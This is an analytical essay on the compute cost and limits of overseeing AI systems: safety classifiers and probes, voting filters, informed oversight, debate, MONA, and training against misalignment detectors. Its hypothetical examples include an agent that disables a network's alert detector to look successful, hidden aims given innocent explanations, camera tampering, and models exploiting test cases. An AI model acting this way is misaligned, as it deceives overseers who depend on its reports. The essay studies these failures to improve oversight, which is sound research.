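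Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with the prompt, because some harmful responses look innocent on their own. The responses were now read by a larger model, so checking took 50% more compute than before.

They then reduced the cost by arranging two classifiers in a cascade. A smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, screened all traffic and passed on the most suspicious tenth. The average cost was therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic. Newer models and more efficient software accounted for much of the remaining saving. The first exchange classifier cost 5.4 times as much to run as the system with all these changes.

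In the final version, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model produces each token, its layers compute many numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs only the weighted sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the sum takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

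The complete system works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange as the model writes. A running average of the scores keeps one odd token from raising an alarm.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, the response continues without any further check.
3. If the average crosses the threshold, a stronger classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

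The researchers tried this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. About 99 in 100 of the probe's alarms therefore ended without a refusal. A false alarm from the probe uses some compute but usually doesn't stop the user from getting an answer, so the probe can be much more sensitive than a filter that refuses directly.

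The probe uses negligible compute, so the average falls from 43% to about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. This nearly eightfold reduction agrees with what the researchers reported.

| System | Compute for checking (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
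| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the 2025 design. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% extra compute when it guards Claude Opus 4. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the 2025 design's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

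The fall in refusals is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built a new version of the 2025 design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Measured against that version, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. Most of the drop since 2025 therefore seems to have come from something other than the probe, such as different thresholds or training.

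A tax of 1% is far below the 120–180% estimated for the story filter, mainly because the story filter rejected more than half of the continuations it was given, while Anthropic's system refused one exchange in 2,000. Even if Anthropic's system redrew after every refusal and the second draw always passed, it would need only 0.05% more draws.

The refusal rate can be this low because few people ask a chatbot for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the filter looks for little else. Refusals can rise quickly when a filter covers more topics. Anthropic's broader filter for Claude Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions. An overseer that guarded against a model's own misbehaviour would have to recognise many more kinds of failure, so we can't infer its refusal rate from the 1% figure.

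### Reusing the generator's own computation

A separate classifier must read the text from the beginning, although the generator has already processed it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested how much computation a filter could save by reusing the generator's processing. They trained detectors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons.

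Of their successful detectors, a probe with a running average needed the least compute, which they estimated at about 0.1% of the generator's. It performed about as well as, or slightly better than, a separate classifier that needed 2%. A simpler probe, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. A few dangerous sentences in a long prompt have little effect on such an average, but a running average can rise sharply when it reaches them.

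The other approach was to copy the generator's last layer and retrain the copy to detect harm. The detector shares all the earlier layers with the generator, whose answers don't change. It added about 4% to the compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 25%. Retraining more layers didn't clearly improve performance. The percentages are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the exact design of its models secret.

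Both detectors also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of harmless traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

If a probe used 0.1% as much compute as the generator and a second stage used as much as the generator, sending 5% of the traffic to the second stage would bring the total for checking to 5.1% of the generator's compute. In the experiments, a cascade could cut the compute used for checking by more than ten times without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the second stage alone, because the first stage cleared harmless prompts that the second would have flagged by mistake.

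These experiments covered only prompts, but rejection sampling needs a detector that scores outputs, as the probe in the 2026 system does. A probe is also faster for this, because it can score each token as the generator produces it, while a separate classifier adds at least a short delay.

### Paying for a lower failure rate

The filters above check most outputs once. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) studies how far the failure rate falls when a system checks each output many times. In this method, a generator writes a draft and n copies of a model vote on it independently. The copies can disagree because each samples its answer at random. If at least k approve, the system releases the draft; otherwise, the generator writes a new one.

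The average cost of an accepted answer, as a multiple of the cost of one draft, is

(1 + n × r)/a,

where r is the cost of one check relative to a draft and a is the share of drafts that pass the vote. This is the earlier formula for the cost of an accepted output, with n checks instead of one.

They tried the method on two tasks with six voters. In the first, GPT-4o-mini answered a maths problem, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model nearly always solved the problem at first but often gave in to the user afterwards. In the second, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it.

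| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without voting | 62% | 22% |
| Failures with voting | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Drafts per accepted answer | 2.4 | 1.14 |
| Cost of one check, relative to a draft | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Cost of an accepted answer, relative to a draft | 6.6 | About 10.8 |

The last figure for the password task comes from applying the formula to their results. That task needed far fewer redraws but cost more, because each check cost more than a draft. The voters rejected 137 drafts, only one of which was acceptable. Almost all of the cost came from checking every draft six times, though most drafts were fine.

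Watts and Sokol say their voting rule required four approvals out of six, but their predictions match their formula only if three were enough. For the maths problem, the formula gives a 15.5% failure rate with three approvals, which matches their prediction and is very close to the rate they measured. With four, it gives a failure rate below 4% at 8.8 times the cost of a draft. Requiring the fourth approval would have cut failures by about three quarters and raised the cost by about a third.

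More voters can reduce failures much further. Suppose a bad draft has a 20% chance of fooling each voter, independently of the others. It then has a 4% chance of fooling two voters and a 0.03% chance of fooling five. Each extra voter adds a fixed cost but multiplies the chance of failure by a fraction, so failures fall exponentially as spending rises. By the researchers' more careful estimate, each tenfold reduction in failures adds about 10 times the cost of a draft on the maths problem and 13 times on the password task.

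Their simpler estimate put the extra cost at less than half of this because it assumed that all bad drafts are equally likely to fool a voter. Some are more convincing, and those survive repeated votes.

Watts and Sokol proved the exponential fall only for cases where the draft that voters approve most often is a safe one. Voting removes random errors, but not a mistake that all the voters tend to make. Suppose each voter approves a bad draft with probability 0.9 and the best good draft with probability 0.8. Requiring 20 unanimous votes then makes the bad draft about ten times as common, relative to the good one, as it was before the vote, and requiring more votes increases that ratio further.

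For this reason, the paper's most striking extrapolation deserves caution. The researchers estimated that failures could fall to one in a trillion with 109 times the compute of a single draft on the maths problem and 160 times on the password task. They based this on 100 sampled drafts for the first task and 50 for the second. A convincing bad draft that the generator produces once in a million attempts would almost certainly not appear in such a sample, but it could account for most of the remaining failures. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible drafts, and recommend testing the method on each application before using it.

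Developers could reduce the compute needed for voting by using voters smaller than the generator, and by having them vote one after another so that the system can stop once the result is certain. For example, if a response needs three approvals out of six and the first three voters approve it, the other three don't need to vote. Voting in sequence takes longer than asking all six at once, however.

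### Costs over long tasks

When an agent takes hundreds of steps, the compute needed for oversight can depend heavily on whether the overseer rereads earlier steps. Suppose a task has 200 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A separate overseer that rereads the whole record at every step processes about 20 million tokens, although the agent has produced only 200,000. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids most of this repetition. A probe avoids it too, because it uses activations that the agent's model has already computed.

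False rejections also accumulate over long tasks. If each step of a harmless 200-step task has an independent 0.05% chance of being falsely rejected, a filter that ends the task at any rejection would stop about 9.5% of such tasks. If the system can instead redraw the rejected step, and the next draw usually passes, false rejections add only about 0.1 draws per task on average.

Missed failures are more expensive to reduce. To keep the chance of any failure over 200 steps below 1%, the failure rate per step has to be about 0.005%. The voting system's failure rate on the password task is 3.2%, about 640 times too high. If that rate keeps falling exponentially with spending, as Watts and Sokol estimate, closing the gap would add roughly 38 times the cost of a draft to every step.

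## Good actions that the overseer cannot recognise as good

Redrawing helps only if the overseer can recognise a good output. Even with unlimited free computing power, an overseer that accepts only what it understands would hold the system back, because it would reject every output that was good for reasons it couldn't follow. A rival without the overseer could use those outputs.

Rejecting good outputs is often harmless. The story filter's false rejections barely hurt the stories, because another sentence usually worked just as well. The loss is much larger when the overseer can't understand the most valuable outputs.

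Suppose an AI system proposes cooling settings for a data centre that spends $100 million a year on cooling. The data centre's engineers can understand proposals that save up to 10%. The system also finds settings that save 25%, but these depend on interactions among thousands of fans, pumps and valves that no engineer can trace. The engineers reject these settings however often the system proposes them, so their company saves $10 million a year, while a rival that trusts its system saves $25 million.

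The rival also takes a risk. If the unexplained settings had a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, the rival would lose an average of $5 million a year and still be $10 million ahead. With a 5% chance, the average loss would exceed the saving, and the cautious company would do better. But if nobody can trace how the settings work, people may not know which probability is closer to the truth.

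If more time or better tools would let the engineers understand the settings, their caution only adds expense. Otherwise, it limits the performance they can reach, however much they spend.

### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Christiano discussed this problem online with a reader who doubted that it was serious. The reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the AI agent to the overseer's level, but developers could strengthen the overseer later.

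Christiano replied that an action may reliably have good consequences even when it is very hard to discover why. He thought it plausible that people rely heavily on such regularities when they act intelligently. An agent under the reader's rule could never use them. Strengthening the overseer might not solve the problem until the agent was also much more capable, and by then there would be more sophisticated actions that worked for reasons even harder to find.

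Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. A regulator that accepted only drugs with a known mechanism would have kept it off the market until then.

Christiano also questioned whether "only accept actions that we understand" has a clear meaning. Any action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't. An overseer that insisted on understanding them all would reject everything, while one that considered only the consequences it could foresee would accept some actions whose harm it had missed.

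### Judging by results

The reader then suggested a looser standard, under which the overseer could approve actions with a good record, as regulators do with drugs, even if it didn't know why they worked. Christiano objected that the agent might then know a reason, unknown to the overseer, why an action that looked good wasn't.

His main example was an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer may see every bit the agent sends, but it can learn almost nothing from them unless it knows what they will do. The owner wants protection and therefore rewards the agent when there seems to have been no attack. The agent looks for the action most likely to earn that reward, which could be stopping the attackers or disabling whatever would have revealed them.

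Suppose the network's detector raises 30 alerts a day. The agent sends a 40-byte command to a server, and the alerts stop. The command may have closed a hole that the attackers were using. Or the agent may have learned from its training data that this detector stops recording when it receives a malformed command of this type. In both cases the overseer sees the same command followed by no alerts. A longer record without alerts would make the overseer more confident without helping it tell the two cases apart.

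The reader pointed out that people run the same risk. Someone with an imperfect detector might try several defences, find one by chance that fools the detector, and then use it more because the attacks seem to have stopped. Christiano had argued that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves usually understand why the decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search. But he had also granted that "things like this have worked before" is too important a form of reasoning to exclude. An overseer needs this reasoning to stay competitive, even though using it means the overseer can be fooled.

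The chance of finding a defence that fools the detector depends heavily on how many are tried. If one defence in 100,000 fools it, a person who tries 20 has a 0.02% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries a million during training will find about ten. Training will favour disabling the detector if that gives a cleaner record than honest defence.

Judging by results is safest when nobody can fake the results and when failures appear quickly and do limited damage. A drug trial comes fairly close, partly because a drug can't adjust its effects to suit the trial, whereas an agent trained to produce good results may adjust its behaviour to suit the evaluation.

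### Asking for an explanation

An agent could also give the overseer a hint by explaining each proposal, but Christiano saw two problems with this. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, which the agent proposing it has little reason to give. Some of the agent's knowledge may also come only from complicated regularities in its training data, which a hint may not be enough to convey.

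A developer could reward the agent for informative explanations. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers a version that Christiano suggested, in which the agent tries to maximise the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This causes problems when a good explanation would lower the rating.

Suppose an agent can copy a painting. The overseer would rate the copy 8 if it thought the work was original and 2 if it knew it was a copy. The agent can also paint a modest original, which would be rated 4. A full explanation earns up to 3 extra points. The secret copy gets 8 points, the explained original 7 and the explained copy 5, so the agent copies in secret.

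Raising the maximum bonus to 10 fixes this case, because the explained original now gets 14 points, the explained copy 12 and the secret copy still 8. But the larger bonus can also make the agent choose a worse painting because it is easier to explain. A painting worth 9 that the agent can explain only a fifth as well would get 11 points and lose to the modest original.

A participant in the same discussion suggested that an agent could search for plans that serve a hidden aim but look good to the overseer, then supply an ordinary explanation with each one. Penalising confusing actions or demanding explanations wouldn't stop it, because its plans wouldn't seem confusing. The participant compared this to lobbying, where a proposal can have a respectable public justification but a different purpose.

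The reader answered that further training should remove the hidden aim, because an agent that cared only about approval would get slightly higher ratings. That may be right, but the resulting agent would still look for any action that earned approval, including actions that exploited flaws in the overseer's judgement.

### What the overseer would have to know

These difficulties led Christiano to the problem of *informed oversight*, which is how to ensure that an overseer knows everything the agent knows that bears on whether its action is good. The overseer needs to know, for example, that a particular command disables the detector, but it doesn't need to understand every calculation inside the agent.

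An overseer that is more intelligent than the agent it oversees may still fail to recognise a good action as good. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y, and B gives it a reward B(y). B wants A to do its best to maximise U(y), the action's true value to B. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict how the estimate will be wrong. Then if A expects a reward of 8 for an action, its best guess of the action's true value is also 8, so the action that A expects to get the highest reward is also the one it believes is best.

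Plagiarism violates this condition. Suppose A writes a story by copying from an obscure book. B could easily confirm the copying if it knew which book to check, but searching a million books at a minute each would take it almost two years, even if B is a far better reader than A. A knows which book it copied, so it knows that B's rating is too high.

The reader suspected that the overseer's disadvantage was a lack of memory, because the agent learns from all its training data while the overseer starts afresh with each action. If so, giving the overseer the same data might help. Christiano agreed that access to the data is a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but there was no guarantee that the overseer could use it as well as the agent. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent's parameters to extract whatever is useful from the data, and an overseer that reasons explicitly may not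 find the same patterns.

Returning to the network, the overseer's rule determines what happens to each of the two commands.

| Overseer's rule | Command that closes the hole for reasons the overseer can't find | Command that disables the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reject whatever is unclear | Rejects | Rejects |
| Judge by results | Accepts | Accepts |
| Know what the agent knows | Accepts | Rejects |

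The table also shows why Christiano thought an efficient aligned system might need informed oversight. If a model trained on past data can predict that an action will turn out well, but the overseer can't, then an agent that depends on the overseer's approval has no incentive to use that knowledge for its owner's benefit. A rival that judges by results will use it. Copying the rival restores competitiveness but brings back the danger that the agent will produce only the appearance of success. (A quantilizer, which limits how much more likely any action can become, can reduce the danger without understanding the action, but it will rarely choose the exceptional ones.)

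*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem with cameras. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome looks good. Some of those sequences involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the pictures correctly, but a person who sees only the predicted pictures won't know about it.

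If the fact is already in the model, developers could try to extract it by training part of the model to answer questions about its plans, for example why it predicts that an action will work. This might require little extra training, since the model would use the same knowledge to choose actions and to answer questions. But it would be difficult to know whether the answers are true, because the developers can check them only on questions they already understand.

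Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. It calls a question-answering system universal, roughly, if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation, meaning that we would trust its answer over the simpler computation's beliefs, however we learned of those beliefs.

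A universal overseer would solve the reward problem. Suppose it rewards each action according to how valuable it expects the action to be. When the agent chooses action a over action b because a has the higher reward, the overseer believes a is better. If we would always defer to the overseer's belief, even after learning everything the agent believes, we must also think a is better.

The argument assumes that the agent keeps choosing the action with the higher reward in new situations. It also relies on what we would trust, which can differ from what is true, so an overseer could persuade us with bad arguments and still meet the definition.

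### Raising the overseer's limit

The most direct remedy is to strengthen the overseer with AI assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes doing this repeatedly. Developers train an agent on tasks that people can judge, then use it to help people judge the next agent, which works on harder tasks.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) divides hard tasks into levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks by themselves. At level two, they need an assistant trained on level-one tasks, and at level three they need one trained on level-two tasks. For example, a person may not be able to find all the bugs in a large program, but an assistant can point to a suspicious line and give an input that makes the program fail. The person then only has to confirm the bug. If confirming it takes a complicated test, another assistant can look for mistakes in the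 test.

Mistakes can accumulate across levels. If the help at each level is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final verdict wrong, five levels give a correct verdict only about 77% of the time. Leike also saw no good way to tell which level a task belongs to. A model might be better at this than its overseers, and might behave well only on the tasks they could evaluate.

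Critiques are a simple form of assistance, and Leike reported some evidence that they help. He and his collaborators gave people summaries written by AI, by humans, and by humans who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. People who also received critiques written by a language model found more flaws in all three kinds of summary, though Leike described the effect as still rather subtle.

He recommended testing assistance with a randomised trial. Researchers take a real answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each evaluator only one of the two, with or without an assistant, and see whether the evaluator finds the flaw. If evaluators found 30% of the flaws alone and 55% with help, the assistant would have improved their oversight, but they would still miss 45% of such flaws.

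A high score might also be misleading. Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant could learn to spot altered answers without understanding what was wrong with them. Deliberate flaws may also be easier to find than the ones an AI system produces itself.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, each looking for flaws in the other's, and a judge decides between them. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those on ten smaller ones, and each of the smaller ones on ten more. Checking the bottom level would mean checking 1,000 claims. If the opponent picks out one disputed claim at each level, the judge has to follow only a single chain of three. A member of Leike's audience had learned to do something similar when physicists told him things about quantum gravity that he didn't really understand. He got two of them to argue with each other.

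Debate depends on the opponent finding the flaw and the judge recognising it. Christiano left open whether debate works. If a model's knowledge comes from a faint pattern across millions of examples, there may be no single claim for an opponent to attack, and the more persuasive side may be wrong.

An overseer might also manage with rare detection. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests giving the agent a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of catching a forbidden action. If the action gains the agent G when undetected, the chance of detection is p and the penalty is P, the agent loses on average when

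P > G × (1 − p)/p.

With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty for a forbidden action has to exceed 99 times the gain from it. With a 0.01% chance, it has to exceed 9,999 times the gain. If the detector also wrongly flags one good action in 1,000, the average penalty for a good action is then about ten times the gain from a forbidden one, and the agent will avoid good actions too unless they are worth more than that. When good and forbidden actions offer similar gains, the false alarm rate has to be lower than the detection rate. The penalty also discourages the agent only during training. An overseer using the same detector in deployment would still release at least 99% of the forbidden actions.

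### Accepting the limit

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") gives up some good actions that the overseer can't recognise in exchange for safety. As an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP (2025) explains, training rewards each action according to how good the overseer expects it to be, without adding the rewards that later actions earn. An agent usually has to take some preparatory step before it can tamper with its own reward. If the overseer doesn't see how that step could lead to a higher reward, it has no reason to approve of the step, so training doesn't encourage it.

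The same rule discourages useful plans whose early steps make no sense to the overseer. But a MONA agent may still do better than an overseer that chooses every action itself, because it can propose actions that the overseer would never have thought of but can recognise as good. It might instead learn to propose what the overseer would have chosen anyway, or actions that look impressive and achieve nothing. How much ability MONA gives up therefore depends on how much better the overseer is at recognising good actions than at thinking of them.

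The experiments with imperfect scorers and small classifiers provide little evidence about this gap, because neither tested actions that were good for reasons nobody could find. Huang and colleagues showed that a weak scorer can make the selected answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues showed that a small classifier and a probe can guard a larger model with few refusals, but the refusal rate measures inconvenience rather than how many dangerous answers got through.

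A probe reads the generator's activations, so it may pick up facts that never appear in the output. But people have to label the examples it learns from, and they can't label a danger they don't understand.

### Where checking is easier than producing

Leike argued that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who won a match without being able to play well, and customers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Where evaluation is easier, an overseer can judge a system much more capable than itself, but how much easier it is varies by task.

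| Task | What the overseer can check | Effect of limited understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Who won | Surcharge |
| Writing ordinary software | Tests, and bugs that an assistant points out | Mostly a surcharge |
| Finding deliberately hidden triggers in software | Little, without knowing the trigger | Ceiling in practice |
| Defending a network | Alerts, which the agent may be able to suppress | Ceiling without informed oversight |
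| Setting economic policy | Results that come late and have many causes | Probably a ceiling on the hardest questions |

An overseer that accepted only the chess moves it understood would reduce a strong program to its own level. It can avoid this by letting the program play thousands of practice games and counting the wins, which requires no understanding of the program's strategy. The overseer's limited understanding then adds computing time but doesn't limit how well the program plays. The same approach works for other tasks if the system can practise safely and the final score can't be faked.

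Software is harder because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. More tests and better assistants will find more ordinary bugs. But suppose a program behaves perfectly unless it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such numbers, and testing a billion per second would take around 10^22 years. The testing would eventually finish, so in principle this is a surcharge, but no developer could do that much testing. An overseer that knew the number could reveal the bad behaviour with a single test.

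Cryptography, which Leike gave as an exception to his rule, also shows how much evaluation depends on what the evaluator knows. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but someone with the key can read the message at once. At many apparent ceilings, the overseer may lack one fact rather than intelligence. This is the best reason for optimism about informed oversight, though the overseer still needs a way to obtain the fact.

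An overseer has no decisive test for an economic policy, and no key that would reveal whether it is good. A government may wait years for the results of a tax reform, and by then many other changes could have affected them. Leike doubted that people have a good way to evaluate such decisions even now. AI assistants could improve the analysis, so extra work on evaluation could overcome part of the limit. But if a system proposed a policy whose benefits nobody could explain or test on a small scale, a careful overseer would have to reject it.

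Alignment research is the most important disputed case. A laboratory can accept very large extra costs for a system that it uses only for research, but more spending won't help where the overseer cannot recognise good work. Leike claimed that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He hoped that level-two oversight would yield research with no flaws that people could confirm once someone pointed them out. This standard would guard well against coding errors in experiments and missing steps in proofs, but much less well against a proposed safety method that passes every available test and fails only when a more capable system finds a way around it.

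## Training a model on the overseer's verdicts

Checking answers in deployment takes a lot of resources because the overseer must evaluate every answer. A developer can instead use the overseer during training, teach the generator to produce what the overseer would have accepted, and then run the generator alone. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to do directly what previously required a slower process of sampling and checking. If it worked perfectly, users would get the filtered system's outputs while the generator drew only one sample per answer.

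The first step of Redwood Research's story project was the filter. In the second step, Redwood planned to train a single generator to be as safe as the filtered system, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier supplying the reward. It expected success to be much easier to measure on this step than on the first, because judging an output takes far fewer resources with a classifier than with a person. When Redwood published this plan in 2021, it had no results for the second step.

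### Two ways to learn from verdicts

The simpler method, described earlier, is to fine-tune the model on accepted samples. Training adjusts the model π′ to maximise the average of log π′(y | x) over accepted outputs y. The optimal π′ is the filtered distribution. In the earlier example with answers A, B and the forbidden C, a perfectly trained model would never produce C. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, so C keeps some small probability.

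The model also gets the fewest training examples on the prompts where it most needs to improve. If the developer draws one output per prompt, a prompt with a 5% acceptance rate contributes one nineteenth as many examples as a prompt with a 95% rate. Drawing until each prompt has an accepted output fixes this, but requires many more draws on the hard prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs as it trains, the overseer rewards each one, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator π, so the model maximises

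average reward − β × KL(π′ ‖ π).

With a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the best solution multiplies the odds of an accepted output against a rejected one by e^(1/β). For β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which would cut C from 60% to about 0.007% and leave A three times as likely as B. Without the penalty, a model that always answered A would earn the full reward, so training might remove the variety that the filter had preserved.

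Developers generally choose reinforcement learning when nobody can write good examples for the model to copy, when judging an answer is easier than writing one, or when they want the model to outperform the people teaching it. If the overseer can produce excellent answers itself, the model can instead learn to imitate the overseer.

### Spreading the cost

Suppose the developer has the overseer judge K outputs during training and the finished model then gives D answers. If a draw costs g and a check costs o, the oversight adds a tax of

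K × (1 + o/g) / D,

leaving out the computing cost of the training itself. Take a draw that costs one cent and a human review that costs $5. Reviewing 50,000 outputs costs about $250,000. Spread over a billion answers, that is a tax of 2.5%, whereas reviewing every answer in use would add at least 50,000%. If the model gives only a million answers before the developer replaces it, the tax is about 2,500%. Amortization therefore favours products with many users, and a specialised system that answers a few thousand difficult questions a year may gain nothing from it.

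Reinforcement learning can need millions of draws, and even an automated overseer may be too expensive to consult on every one. If the overseer judges a share s of the draws, judging costs s × o/g times as much as drawing, where o is the cost of judging one draw and g is the cost of generating it. An overseer ten times as costly as the model must therefore judge fewer than a tenth of the draws if judging is to cost less than drawing. If it judges one in 100, judging adds 10% to the cost of drawing.

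For the outputs nobody judges, training can use a model that predicts the verdict and takes little compute to run. How well this works is uncertain. An agent rewarded by a simple rule, such as the score in a game, can learn the rule almost exactly and test many possible moves against it. If the reward comes from a slow and complicated overseer, the agent has to work from a rough imitation, which may also take longer to run than a simple rule. It may therefore search fewer moves and judge them less accurately. This would make the agent less capable, in addition to the resources spent on the verdicts. A developer may still accept this, because giving up reinforcement learning could be a much greater loss.

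### What disappears with the check

A distilled model's outputs reach the user unchecked. The overseer approved other outputs during training, and the developer has to hope that the new ones resemble those.

That hope is weakest for rare failures. If a model fails once in a million outputs, the chance of finding any failure in a review of 50,000 outputs is about 5%. Over a billion outputs, the same model would fail about a thousand times. Testing has the same problem, because a developer would need about three billion outputs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

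Developers can improve their odds of finding failures by choosing what to review. Redwood Research noted that fewer than 1% of randomly chosen fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so random prompts would mostly test the model on cases where behaving well was easy. It also recommended having people label outputs that only just pass the classifier. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, an output it rates as 99.1% safe is nine times as likely to be a failure as one it rates as 99.9% safe.

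Redwood added that any other trick for finding a classifier's mistakes can also run in deployment, as an extra input to the verdict. A developer who stops running the overseer loses that option.

A compromise is to distil the model and keep the filter. In the story experiment, most of the estimated tax of 120–180% came from redrawing. If training raised the full loop's acceptance rate to 99%, the tax would fall to about 12%, and most of it would come from the checks. Every output would still pass a check, but training on the classifier's verdicts might have taught the generator to produce failures that this classifier can't detect.

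Suppose that 90% of a generator's outputs are good, 9.9% are visibly bad, and 0.1% are bad in a way the overseer misses. Filtering leaves about 0.11% of released outputs bad, because it doesn't change the ratio of missed failures to good outputs. Reinforcement learning can do worse. The missed failures earn the same reward as good outputs, so training does not discourage them, and if they score slightly higher, it can make them as common as the penalty allows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, described earlier, showed this general pattern, with real quality falling as the score kept rising.

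Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that, in both safety training and the benchmarks used to evaluate models, scores can improve while the property they are supposed to measure stays uncertain. One of their examples is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about models that exploited visible test cases instead of completing the task. They treat such reports as evidence that this can happen under particular conditions, not as a measure of how often it does.

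### Train on the test or keep it back?

A developer with a good test for misalignment can train a model against it or use it only to validate trained models. The 2025 essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares these uses in a simplified setting. It assumes that a training idea picked at random from the developer's list has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time, and misaligned models fail it 90% of the time, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make the model pass.

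According to the essay, the chance of alignment should stay at about 10% if the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test, because training would just make detectable misalignment undetectable. This is an intuition about how training behaves and does not follow from the numbers.

The alternative is to save the test until the end, discard any model that fails, and train a new one using a different idea. This is rejection sampling applied to whole models. Of the models trained, 9% are aligned and pass (0.1 × 0.9), and 9% are misaligned and pass (0.9 × 0.1), so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

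The improvement from 10% to 50% is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs an average of 5.6 training runs to get one that does. If a run costs $10 billion, the developer spends about $56 billion, while a rival who trains on the test may need only one run to get a model that looks equally safe. Refraining from training on the test therefore carries its own alignment tax, here about 460% of the cost of one training run.

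Worse tests require many more training runs. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Combining several independent tests would help. Suppose aligned models pass each test 80% of the time and misaligned ones 40%. A model that passes seven such tests has a 56% chance of being aligned, but only about one training run in 270 produces a model that passes all seven.

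The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A reader of the essay doubted this, because alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or hard enough that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps training until some model passes will then end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, no more often than without the test. A model that passes at the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%, but one that passes after two failures is aligned with probability of only about 1%, because the failures are evidence that no idea works. The developer would therefore do better to stop after repeated failures.

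Withholding the test isn't always better, either. In general, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

(chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes) × odds of alignment before the test.

Training on the test lowers the first factor, perhaps to 1, but it may raise the second. In the essay's example, training on the test would be the better choice if it made more than half of all models aligned, even if the developer then learned nothing from the test. This could happen if the test is hard to fake early in training, while the model is still weak, and if the values a model acquires then tend to last. But if the test penalises admitting mistakes, a dishonest model might pass it more easily than an honest one, and selecting the models that pass would then favour dishonest models.

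A developer with several tests can train on some and reserve the others. The reserved tests are less useful if they share the weaknesses of the tests used in training, and it is hard to find out whether they do. The developer can also use a test on experimental runs it doesn't intend to deploy, to learn which training ideas to drop.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, hopes to train against rare failures without having to observe any. One of its researchers describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Developers would note each new structure as it forms in the model's weights during training, and use this information to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe on realistic inputs. They would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

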